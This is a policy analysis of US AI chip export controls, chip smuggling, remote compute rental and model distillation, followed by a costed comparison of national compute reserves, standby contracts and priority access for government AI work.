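BIS partly relaxed its controls on China in January 2026, when it began considering exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case. Nvidia said in November that it had stopped selling the H200 there under licence. Its $2.4 billion of Chinese sales in the three months to October came from weaker chips, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

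Congress may soon make the rules stricter. Eastland reports that by December 4 congressional leaders had agreed to add the AI Overwatch Act to the annual defence bill, but that neither chamber had passed the final package. For at least 18 months, the Act would stop sales to China of Blackwell-class chips, which are a generation newer than the H200.

### American buyers first

The GAIN AI Act, which the Senate passed in October 2025 as part of its defence bill, would have given American buyers priority for advanced chips. According to Mondaq's *"America First" For AI Chips*, a chipmaker seeking an export licence would have had to certify that it had offered the chips to American buyers first, had no backlog of American orders and did not expect the export to create one. It would also have had to certify that it was not offering foreign customers better terms, and that those customers would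 not use the chips to compete with Americans outside their home market. A federal laboratory and a startup would both have counted as American buyers, with equal priority.

Supporters argued that every advanced chip sold abroad was one that American researchers and companies could not use. Opponents doubted that a domestic shortage was likely and feared that foreign buyers would turn to Chinese suppliers. The 2026 shortage counts against the first objection, but the second could still be right.

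In a shortage, the backlog condition would have worked almost like an export ban. An American company could also have blocked a sale to a foreign rival by placing an order it did not need, at almost no cost if it could cancel for free. Congress could have discouraged this by counting only orders with a large non-refundable deposit.

The House's defence bill had no matching provision. Nvidia lobbied against the Act with White House support, and negotiators left it out of the final law, according to Eastland and Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). A year later, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang told senators that the best chips should go to American companies. Senator Jim Banks, the Act's sponsor, asked why Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting it, and Huang said he didn't know the Act's details.

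The January 2026 rule on the H200, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), keeps some of the same priority for American customers. An exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay American orders for any of its advanced chips or divert foundry capacity from them. It can ship China at most half as many H200s as it has shipped to American customers, so China can receive at most a third of the combined total.

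The promise about delays is weaker than it looks because it allows for "normal lead times". If American customers usually wait six months, a six-month wait may not count as a delay.

### Buying before the rule arrives

Buyers can stockpile before a restriction only if they expect it, and BIS has given them very different amounts of notice. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which tightened the limits on China, appeared in the Federal Register on October 25 and took effect 23 days later, on November 17. The Diffusion Rule gave companies 120 days. The November 2026 rule became public three days before it took effect, although companies had another 30 days to complete some shipments already on the way.

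BIS tried to prevent a rush during the Diffusion Rule's 120-day period. It planned to count exports toward country allowances from January 1, 2025, a date before it announced the rule, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. A middle-tier buyer that hurried to import 10,000 chips in February would have reduced its country's remaining allowance by 10,000.

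Short notice does less to prevent stockpiling when buyers have been expecting a restriction for months. In August 2023, the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, mostly A800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 controls. About $4 billion of the total was for delivery in 2024. The October 2023 rule then covered the A800, so Nvidia could not fill most of those orders without a licence.

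Something similar happened with the H20 in 2025. The Information reported that Chinese companies had ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of the year. In April, the US government began requiring a licence to export the chip to China. Nvidia reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales that quarter before the requirement took effect, and said it could not ship another $2.5 billion. It also took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and commitments to suppliers. The sales were less than a third of the reported orders, so order figures can greatly exaggerate how many chips a country has stockpiled.

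These buyers were probably acting mostly out of precaution. They run large online services and could use the chips themselves, whereas a speculator buys chips to resell at a higher price after a ban. Some of the demand in early 2025 was unrelated to export controls, because Chinese companies wanted H20s to run DeepSeek's new models. Sales figures alone cannot separate these motives. Whether the buyers installed, stored or resold the chips would be better evidence.

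Because chips lose value as they age, a speculator needs better odds than with gold. Suppose a trader buys an H100 for $25,000 and resells it for $50,000 if a ban follows. Without a ban, the chip loses 30% of its value in a year, or $7,500. The trade makes money on average only if the chance of a ban is above about 23%, compared with one in sixteen in the earlier gold example. A cloud company would lose less because it can rent out the chip while it waits.

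The evidence that ordinary commercial buyers hoarded in 2026 is weaker. Some AI companies tried to transfer surplus leases to others in November, but they seem to have leased too much more from excessive caution than to profit from scarcity. Nobody has published figures showing how much of the shortage such buyers caused.

### Smuggled chips

Huang told the Senate on December 3, 2026, that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He denied that Nvidia had knowingly broken export rules. Nvidia supplies companies that build its chips into servers and sell the servers to clouds and data centres. Huang said the diversion happened among "our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times, 2026, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*).

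The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Its researchers inferred the total from partial evidence such as press investigations. The median is nearly three times what the Diffusion Rule would have let an ordinary middle-tier country import in three years. Smuggling at the high end of the range would seriously weaken the controls, though at the low end it would be a minor problem.

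The Megaspeed case shows how slowly investigators can trace chips. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, in 2024. It asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month, according to IBTimes UK's *'You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?'*. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said the company stopped after attempts to inspect some shipments were blocked. In December 2026, the Justice Department was still investigating, and Nvidia said it had found no proof that Megaspeed had smuggled chips. Ending sales closed one suspected smuggling route but could not recover chips already missing.

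Tracking could speed up the search for smuggled chips. The Chip Security Act, which congressional leaders have agreed to add to the defence bill, would require exported AI chips to have location tracking or a way to monitor inventory. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but at the end of November Nvidia said it would require smaller cloud customers outside the United States to use software that can show US auditors where the customers' processors are. A signal from Shanghai would be strong evidence of smuggling, but if the signal stopped, the chip might be broken, disconnected or stolen, so inspectors would still have to visit.

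### Rented access abroad

When a Chinese company rents time in a foreign data centre, only data and results cross the border. Tracking the chip's location doesn't reveal the rental, because the chip stays where the exporter sent it.

The amount of compute involved can be much larger than a few smuggled servers. In early 2025, CSIS expected ByteDance, TikTok's owner, to lease 628 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027. That would power more than 400,000 chips at roughly 1.5 kilowatts each.

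The November 2026 rule requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or other embargoed countries. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). BIS (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies from using remote computing to get around limits on shipments. Commercial recommender systems, which choose what users see on shopping and social media sites, are exempt. The exemption may matter a good deal to ByteDance, although a data centre can use the same chips to train other models.

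Chips installed before the rule took effect can also need a licence if the operator starts renting them to Chinese companies above the threshold, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Exporters must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers' ownership. If an operator can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter must resolve that warning sign before shipping.

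The threshold applies to one data centre or to several that share work over a network. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators and stay below the limit at every one, if those operators had no other Chinese customers. It could use the 7,000 chips to answer users' questions, because each site can handle some of them separately. Training one large model would be harder, because linking the sites would probably make their capacity count together. The rule therefore limits large training runs better than it limits everyday use.

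It is too early to judge enforcement. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). But Asian data centres were looking for American tenants within weeks, so the rule appears to have deterred some rentals before BIS had punished anyone.

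BIS still controls rentals indirectly, through its export rules for the chips. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote access itself (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). That power would matter most if courts rejected BIS's claim that a new customer can trigger an export rule for a chip that hasn't moved. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about earlier rentals contestable.

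### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a new model on a hosted model's answers, so only the answers cross the border. This can cost much less than developing the same abilities from scratch, but the developer still needs chips to train and run the new model. Chip controls can therefore slow distillation and limit how many people use the new model, but they can't block the answers themselves.

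The model's host can best detect this, by looking for many accounts that ask similar questions, pay in the same way or send unusually systematic requests. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so a limit on each account's use would have caught little, and Anthropic had to recognise that the accounts were working together.

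Anthropic competes with these companies and favours stricter chip controls, so it stands to benefit from the accusation. Its figures cover only the campaigns it found. Closing the accounts stops the developer from using them to collect more answers, but the developer keeps those it already has. The strong performance of Moonshot's Kimi K3 doesn't show how much distillation contributed, since Moonshot also does its own research.

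### The same channels inside one country

Smuggling would matter least between official and private users in the same country, because private companies can normally buy advanced chips legally and have little reason to steal a government server if they can rent a similar one. Location tracking would not catch a contractor that used priority chips for commercial work, since the chips would be where they should be.

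Rented access would be a bigger problem because an agency or contractor with cheap or guaranteed computing time could run jobs for a private company without moving any hardware. The BIS approach of asking who ultimately benefits from the computing would be useful. A government could require operators to record the customer and purpose of each large job, then check a sample. Operators would not need to record every small job, because a few minutes on one GPU are worth little to a company looking for scarce capacity.

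When the tiers apply to models, restricted capabilities could leak through distillation. A company approved to use a restricted cyber model for its own defence could collect the model's answers and use them to train a product for customers without approval. Developers can watch for this on their own servers but not easily on a classified network they can't see into, so agencies would have to keep records there and control what leaves the network. Stealing the weights or an account, as in the unauthorised use of Mythos, would be a more direct route to the model.

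Any tier meant to keep a capability from private users will also get harder to maintain as the capability gets cheaper. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models how falling costs increase the number of people and organisations for whom acquiring a capability is worthwhile. A private company that could not afford to imitate a restricted model this year might be able to next year, even without a leak. Falling costs are less of a problem for a tier that gives official users priority on a shared cluster. If private companies find a cheaper way to do their work, they may need less of the cluster, which does not harm the agencies that have priority.

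## Compute reserves compared with access tiers

Priority orders, customer lists and export tiers all divide capacity among users who want it at the same time. With a reserve, official users instead secure capacity before they need it. Federal science officials, a military officer, a think tank and OpenAI have each proposed a compute reserve for the United States. They disagree mainly about who should own the chips. Most practical experience comes from the COVID-19 pandemic.

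### The COVID-19 consortium

In March 2020, federal agencies, universities and companies began pooling supercomputer time for coronavirus research through the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium. *Using Bayesian Optimization to Accelerate Virtual Screening for the Discovery of Therapeutics* (2020) lists the Energy Department, NASA, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft among its early members. By October 2021 the consortium had 43 members and more than 600 petaflops of computing power (600 quadrillion operations a second), according to *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021), a blueprint for a permanent successor by the federal National Science and Technology Council.

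The consortium set up its procedures within a week, largely by borrowing the National Science Foundation's system for reviewing proposals. Scientists proposed projects, and reviewers matched the good ones to suitable machines. The consortium received more than 180 proposals, and over 100 went ahead, on subjects ranging from the structure of the virus to the delivery of medical supplies.

Members took part voluntarily, without formal partnership agreements. This saved time but limited the consortium to open, publishable research, which excluded much of the private work on treatments. *Pandemic Informatics* (2020), a paper for the Computing Community Consortium, notes that setting up the scheme still took significant effort and that any delay can be critical in a pandemic.

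The consortium was a voluntary form of priority access. None of its members had been keeping machines idle for an emergency, so pandemic projects took computing time from other scientists and delayed their work. The staff who ran the machines had to support the pandemic projects on top of their usual work.

### The 2021 blueprint

The National Science and Technology Council wanted to settle the terms before the next emergency. A programme office would recruit providers, sign agreements with them and write criteria for starting and ending an activation. A separate federal body would approve the criteria, and the office could ask it to activate the reserve for an unforeseen crisis. Scientists applying for access would have to show that they were ready to start and explain how their work could affect the crisis, which machines they needed and how they would publish the results. The office would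 also run at least one exercise a year.

For federally funded machines, the Council suggested compensating providers with extra hardware. Suppose a laboratory plans to buy 1,000 servers and the reserve pays for another 200. In normal times the laboratory uses all 1,200 for its own work, so none sit idle, but in an emergency it has to hand over 600. Compared with not joining, it has 400 fewer servers during emergencies and 200 more the rest of the time, so it gains overall as long as emergencies take up less than a third of the machine's life. The laboratory's less urgent projects lose capacity in an emergency, but their owners have the extra capacity until then.

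The Council estimated that the programme office would cost $2 million a year and the software connecting the machines another $2 million. The extra hardware would cost far more, at 20% of what each participating agency spends on computing. The Council proposed only to explore ways of reimbursing commercial clouds.

### What the exercise found

*National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report* (Cohen and Patel, 2024) describes the results of an exercise held on August 21, 2024. Twenty experts, mostly from federal agencies and national laboratories, discussed how the reserve would handle two hypothetical disasters, a huge leak of liquefied natural gas in Chesapeake Bay and an eruption of Mount Rainier.

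The participants could not say which emergencies should activate the reserve. The disaster agency FEMA had more than a dozen emergencies in effect at the time, too many to activate the reserve for each one, but waiting for another event on the scale of COVID-19 would make the reserve almost useless. The participants also did not decide whether the reserve should support research or emergency operations. Predicting how volcanic ash will affect the atmosphere is research and can take weeks, whereas planning evacuation routes has to be finished in hours.

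A lack of legal authority may be a bigger obstacle to a compute reserve than technology. An agency may need a formal agreement, or even a new law, before it can share computers or data with another agency, and getting one can take months even during a crisis. A reserve could therefore have plenty of chips and still be unable to share them in time.

No companies took part in the exercise, so it could not show whether a cloud provider would move paying customers off its machines when asked. The reserve now has a pilot office, whose members include the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the National Institutes of Health. NITRD, the federal programme for information technology research, describes the office as an initiative to "envision a pathway" to rapid computing access and lists no activity after a March 2025 workshop.

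### The Civil Reserve Air Fleet

The Council modelled its reserve partly on the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, in which airlines promise aircraft to the US military for emergencies. The fleet had 25 member airlines in March 2025, including Delta, United, FedEx and UPS, according to Air Mobility Command's *Civil Reserve Air Fleet*.

When the military runs short of its own transport aircraft, it first asks for volunteers. If too few come forward, the head of US Transportation Command can activate part of the fleet with the defence secretary's approval. Stage I is for minor regional crises and disaster relief, Stage II for a major war in one region, and Stage III for national mobilisation. Airlines have between 24 and 72 hours to provide aircraft and crews, depending on the stage. They still operate the aircraft and can refuse a mission because of operational risk.

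In return, members get preference for the military's peacetime charter business. An airline therefore earns money every year for a duty it may never have to perform, and its crews get practice at military work. Inspectors check an airline before it joins, and the military reviews its safety, finances and performance every six months.

In the fleet's first seventy years, the military activated it three times: for the Gulf War in 1990, the invasion of Iraq in 2003 and the evacuation of Kabul in 2021. Owning enough aircraft for those three occasions would have been very expensive. But the record provides little evidence of how the arrangement would work under Stage III, because the military had never used that stage.

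A data centre can't take secret work until officials have approved its security and staff, whereas an aircraft can carry military cargo as soon as the airline has emptied it. The military can also spread its requests over 25 airlines, but a few companies own most of the large AI clusters, so one company's refusal would matter more.

### OpenAI's case for a dedicated stock

Chris Lehane of OpenAI wrote to congressional leaders on May 26, 2026, four days after the New York Times reported the intelligence agencies' secret $9 billion request for AI computing. He asked for a ready supply of chips, data centres, energy and technical operators for national security work, which he called "strategic compute". He said it should be reserved for that work, secure, regularly renewed and under government control. He compared it to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the federal oil stockpile that protects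 the country against supply disruptions and foreign pressure.

His best argument is that an agency waiting for a model before it orders the chips will always be late, because developers release better models every few months and a new secure data centre takes much longer to build. Los Alamos could run o3 because it already had the Venado supercomputer.

Lehane did not say how many chips the government needs, what they would cost or why it should own them rather than contract for access. OpenAI has a commercial interest, since it sells models that would run on the chips, and the letter promotes its Daybreak and trusted-access programmes. The shortage at the intelligence agencies was real, but it is better evidence for buying enough chips for everyday work than for keeping extra chips for an emergency.

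### The case for standby rights

Carroll (2026), a Space Force major and fellow at Georgetown's CSET, argues against stockpiling GPUs in *The US military needs a commercial backup plan for an AI chip crisis*, published in The Hill. Carroll expects that a military at war would need thousands of GPUs at short notice to retrain its AI systems as conditions changed. If the government bought them in advance, it could end up competing with commercial buyers for scarce chips that sat idle between crises, and there might still be too few for a war with China. Companies invested an estimated $320 billion in AI hardware in 2025. Carroll prefers contracts, similar to those of the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, that would let the military use commercial GPUs under predefined emergency conditions.

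Retraining suits a standby right because it needs many chips for a short time. If a job takes 28,000 chip-days and divides perfectly among the chips, 1,000 dedicated chips would finish it in 28 days. With a standby right over 7,000 chips, the job would take four days, or 11 days if the handover took a week.

The objection that chips would sit idle is weaker, because agencies that already lack chips for their normal work would use the first ones they bought every day. Carroll's warning that government purchases would raise prices depends on the size and speed of those purchases. The $9 billion request was small next to Nvidia's sales, though a sudden order for one scarce type of chip could raise prices more.

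Secrecy is the hardest part of the proposal, because current rules keep classified work out of commercial data centres, which may employ foreign nationals and have weaker physical security. Carroll would use software to control who can see the data and to remove it afterwards. She notes that Google Cloud already protects sensitive but unclassified government information this way. She admits that such controls aren't foolproof and wants the government to fund research on them. Until that research succeeds, her standby right would be safest for work that is urgent but not secret.

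Andreas Theodoropoulos, an analyst at the Washington think tank Special Competitive Studies Project (2026), proposes a "Strategic Compute Reserve" of commercial data centres. Officials would secure and certify the centres in peacetime so that providers could convert them to classified work in a war. This would remove much of the delay in the handover, but it would cost more than a simple contract because the owner would have to meet military security standards every day in a building that mostly serves ordinary customers.

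Theodoropoulos cites the war with Iran as evidence of how fast demand can grow. In the first 38 days, the military's daily token use rose by 4,425%, to a peak of 20 billion, an average of about 231,000 a second. If each chip processed 100 tokens a second, an illustrative figure, about 2,300 chips could handle the average load on the busiest day. Venado has slightly more chips than that, so a modest dedicated stock might have met this demand. The think tank's argument for converting commercial data centres depends more on its expectation that a war with China would need far more computing than the Pentagon plans to buy.

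### Paying to keep options open

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) make a more general argument for preparing early. They think governments should avoid heavy regulation of AI for now but spend almost any amount on being able to act later. They argue that even if a measure has a 95% chance of being wasted, a 5% chance of improving the outcome of such an important technology justifies the money.

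Their proposals concern knowledge and staff rather than chips. They include reporting rules, protection for whistleblowers, better testing and a "reserve corps" of private experts the government could call on in an emergency. The same reasoning could support a compute reserve, but it would support almost any design, so it doesn't help a government choose between buying a billion dollars of chips and signing a billion dollars of standby contracts.

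Winter and Bullock leave out wider emergency powers under the Defense Production Act because a government could abuse them. The risk of abuse also matters when choosing between a standby contract and a dedicated stock. A standby contract with a published trigger limits when officials can take capacity, whereas they can use a dedicated stock at any time and for any lawful purpose. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 456*, supports Winter and Bullock's recommendations but warns that a determined government can turn a mild power into a much more forceful one. Officials could do this to a standby right by stretching the definition of an emergency. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which was fighting the Pentagon in court at the time.

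### Forward purchase

A government can also agree now to buy chips or computing time on a fixed future date. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for forward markets in compute, similar to those for oil or wheat, to help startups and universities that couldn't afford long contracts with large cloud companies. Market sources told MeriTalk that no such market existed then. By November 2026 companies were at least trading GPU leases, and an agency could have used these trades to secure capacity or resell what it didn't need.

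A forward purchase of the chips themselves is an early order. In the National Academies' *Why Experts Are Calling for a New Strategy*, an expert named Folks advises the Defense Department to work with chip designers to be "ahead of the pack" in ordering each new generation. The intelligence agencies' trouble with Grace Blackwell shows why ordering early matters, although they would also have had to order suitable buildings.

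An early order adds to total supply only if manufacturers have time to expand production. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) reported in May that chip manufacturing was becoming a binding constraint. If so, a government order for delivery within a few months would mostly divert chips from AI companies, as a rated order does.

The crisis may also stop chip deliveries. RealClearWire's *America's AI Advantage Runs Into Trouble in the Strait of Hormuz* (2026) describes how the closure of the strait from February 28 disrupted supplies of helium, specialty chemicals and metals to chip plants worldwide. A war over Taiwan would disrupt chip supplies far more. Chips that are already running would keep working, whether the government owned them or had a standby right to use them.

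### What a thousand chips would cost

CSIS estimated that 50,000 H100s would cost $1.25 billion, or $25,000 each, and BCG put the rent at $2.64 an hour in April 2026. If the chips have a useful life of five years, and housing, powering and staffing 1,000 of them costs $3 million a year, a dedicated stock of 1,000 costs $8 million a year, including $5 million in depreciation.

Renting the same 1,000 chips costs about $63,000 a day, or $23.1 million a year. Assume also that a cloud company charges 10% of the full-year rent, or $2.3 million, for a standby right, plus the normal rent when officials use the chips. With everyday priority, officials pay only the rent.

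| Days of official use in a year | Dedicated stock | Standby right | Everyday priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $8.0 million | $2.3 million | 0 |
| 30 | $8.0 million | $4.2 million | $1.9 million |
| 90 | $8.0 million | $8.0 million | $5.7 million |
| 365 | $8.0 million | $25.4 million | $23.1 million |

Owning a stock of chips costs less than holding a standby right if the agency uses the chips more than about 90 days a year. For a single 30-day emergency in five years, the stock would cost $40 million and the standby right $13.5 million. An agency should therefore own the chips it uses most days and contract for those it rarely needs.

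If H100 rents rose to $4 an hour, the break-even point would fall to 47 days, and rents did rise during 2026. Using a classified building would raise the break-even point, because it would cost more than the $3 million a year assumed for housing, power and staff.

Priority looks cheapest at every level of use up to about four months, but only because the table leaves out the cost to displaced customers. They get no fee for the risk of losing their chips. A standby fee can compensate them if the cloud company passes it on as a discount.

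Under a full-year forward contract, the agency pays $23.1 million whether or not it uses the chips, though it can recover some of this by reselling spare hours. If the rent fell from $2.64 to $1.96, its level in late 2025, the agency would pay about $6 million more than the market price. If the rent rose, the agency would save money.

### Speed, secrecy and ageing

For an occasional emergency, a standby right to compute is cheaper than a dedicated stock of it, but slower and less suited to secret work.

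| | Dedicated stock | Standby right | Everyday priority | Forward purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed in a crisis | Immediate | Days, or longer without preparation | Fast on a shared service | None before the agreed date |
| Secret work | Yes, on an approved site | Only on certified sites, or with new software controls | Not on an ordinary commercial cloud | Depends on where the chips go |
| Who bears the ageing | The government | The provider | The provider | The government, if it buys chips |
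| Effect on private users | Fewer chips at all times | A large loss in a declared emergency | Smaller losses at any time | Fewer chips from a known date |
| What could start a run | News of a large government order | Signs that an emergency is near | Fear of frequent interruptions | Expectation of higher prices |
| Likely leakage | Contractors using spare chips | Little before activation | Agencies passing on cheap hours | Resale of contracts |

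A dedicated stock of chips is less useful than its size suggests because the chips age. If new chips double in performance every two years, a government that replaced a fifth of its stock each year would have between 40% and 56% of the computing power of an equally large stock of new chips. A standby right avoids this problem if the contract promises an amount of computing rather than particular machines, because the provider must then deliver that amount even as its machines age.

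A government can combine a compute reserve with tiered access. In the earlier example of 1,000 units, official demand rises from 200 to 600 in a crisis. With a standby right over 400 units and a seven-day handover, official users are short by 2,800 unit-days. If they also own 100 spare units, the shortfall drops to 2,100. The reduction is modest, but the spare units are available from the first hour, when an agency may be trying to stop a cyberattack, and they can be on a classified network. They are worth their cost mainly for work that is both urgent and secret.

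### How far the oil comparison holds

Congress created the Strategic Petroleum Reserve in 1975, after the Arab oil embargo, and the government stores the oil in underground salt caverns. Lehane acknowledged that compute is different from oil but did not say how.

A government can stockpile oil and use it faster in an emergency. Ninety barrels can supply one barrel a day for 90 days or three a day for 30. Computing time can't be saved this way, because a thousand chips provide a thousand chip-days every day and any that nobody uses are lost. To triple its computing in an emergency, a government needs three times as many chips or the right to take over someone else's.

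Unlike oil, chips go out of date, so they lose value even in storage. But an emergency doesn't use them up, so the government doesn't have to refill the reserve afterward.

The two reserves also help different people. When the government sells oil from the caverns, the added supply lowers the price for everyone, including motorists and airlines. OpenAI's proposed stock would serve official users, and private users would benefit only indirectly, through better national defence or because agencies with their own chips had less need to take commercial ones.

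The comparison does hold for foreign pressure. A country with chips already installed before a blockade of Taiwan is better off than one that has only ordered them. That is a reason to have many working chips in the United States, though the government doesn't have to own them.

### When private users need the chips too

Air travel tends to fall in wartime, as it did in 1991 and 2003, so airlines could spare aircraft when the military wanted them. Commercial demand for compute could instead rise in an emergency. In a large cyberattack, banks, hospitals and security companies would all want to scan their systems just as government agencies claimed their standby capacity.

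If private demand in the earlier example rose from 900 units to 1,200, private users would still get only 400 after the handover, a third of what they needed. Some of the work left undone would be defence against the same attack, so officials could make the emergency worse by taking chips from a hospital's security supplier. The contract should therefore name the kinds of work that providers must not interrupt.

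Training new models is the best work to interrupt, because developers regularly save their progress and can resume later. Training may even be able to continue on fewer chips. Clark describes a Google method, Decoupled DiLoCo, that trains a model on separate groups of chips, so the others can continue when one group fails. In a test with many simulated failures, 88% of the computing was still useful, compared with 58% under an older method. Google designed the method for hardware failures and tested it on fairly small models, but a provider could use a similar one to give up a group of chips in an emergency.

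Cloud companies could also let customers choose whether to accept interruptions in return for a discount. They already sell some computing this way, and a government could attach its standby right to that capacity first. In the cost example, the $2.3 million fee would pay for a 10% discount on all 1,000 chips. Many customers would probably accept the discount if they expected one 30-day interruption in five years, which is less than 2% of their time. This would also reduce the danger of a run, because customers who couldn't tolerate an interruption would already be on other machines.

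A provider may be tempted to break its promise if rents rise. If they returned to their early 2024 level of $8 an hour per chip, a company that had promised 1,000 chips at $2.64 would give up about $3.9 million over 30 days by keeping its promise. The penalty for refusing must exceed that amount. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, a supercomputer maker and consortium member, told the National Science and Technology Council that providers should not be able to opt out when their machines match a need. It also warned that the emergency might disable the reserve. A standby right over one large data centre is of little use if the centre loses power or is attacked, so officials would need rights over several.

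### When the model's owner objects

Standby rights cover only chips. To run Claude or ChatGPT on them, an agency also needs the developer's permission and a copy of the weights, and a cloud company can't provide either for a model it doesn't own. If Anthropic refused, as it refused the Pentagon's terms in early 2026, the government would have a powerful cluster but no model of that quality to run on it, unless a competing developer supplied one. It could also use an open-weight model. A dedicated stock has the same weakness, except that the agency can keep running any copy already installed.

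An agency could instead buy priority for requests to the developer's hosted model, and the developer would supply the chips. That works for unclassified tasks if the developer agrees in advance. But taking over chips in an emergency can undermine this plan. For example, Anthropic rents much of its computing power from SpaceX, so if officials claimed SpaceX's chips, they could slow down the model that they and other defenders were using.

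The model therefore needs its own agreement, signed at the same time as the one for the chips. A developer could deposit encrypted weights at a certified site and update them with each release, and officials would receive the key only when the emergency begins. The agreement would also have to list the permitted uses, so that disputes over uses such as autonomous weapons are settled before an emergency. Airlines in the Civil Reserve Air Fleet can refuse a mission because of operational risk, and a developer would probably want a similar right. The government could rely less on the model if that right were broad, but a developer with no right to refuse might never sign. Officials would then be left with the Defense Production Act, whose application to AI models is legally unsettled.
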